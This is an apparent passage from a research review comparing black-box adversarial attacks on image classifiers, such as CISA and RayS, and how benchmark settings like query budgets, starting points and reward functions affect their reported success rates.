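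CISA, the attack that uses a substitute model, had both the highest success rate and the lowest average query count in all four combinations of goal and norm on ResNet-50. An attack that leads on both also has the largest area under the success curve, so its ranking doesn't depend on how failures are counted. The order of the attacks also stayed the same across the five random sets of 1,000 ImageNet pictures, one per class, that Zheng and colleagues drew. Individual pictures varied widely, and an average over successes leaves out those that resisted every attack or took a great many queries.

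They also plot perturbation size against queries for untargeted L∞ attacks, but measure size as mean squared error, which is based on L2 distance. This puts RayS at a disadvantage because it changes every value by the same amount, so a perturbation with an L∞ size of 0.03 has a mean squared error of 0.0009. Random noise with the same L∞ size on an ImageNet picture has an error about 21 times lower. RayS still reached low errors with few queries, which is more impressive given this disadvantage.

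Even when a study tests every attack under the same conditions, its results may differ from another study's. In BlackboxBench's targeted L∞ tests on defended ImageNet models, RayS succeeded on more than 70% of pictures in every case. In the 2026 tests by Yuan and colleagues, it succeeded on none, even though the ImageNet network was undefended and the perturbation limit was much looser, at 0.2. BlackboxBench allowed 20 times as many queries. It also describes decision-based attacks as starting from a picture that already meets the goal, whereas Yuan and colleagues started RayS from the original picture. Either difference could have a large effect on an attack whose main difficulty is reaching the target class at all. Yuan and colleagues were also testing their own attack, so their results are less independent than a benchmark's.

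Neither comparison isolates the effect of the objective function. BlackboxBench doesn't test the ratio reward or the weighted sum, and its attacks also differ in how they generate candidate changes.

Yan and colleagues came closer to a controlled test when they changed only the reward thresholds in their Policy-Driven Attack, but every version rewarded progress towards a smaller boundary distance. Huang and colleagues leave other reward functions for DBAR to future work. A test of these functions would be simple to set up, since the networks, starting spread and query budget could stay the same.
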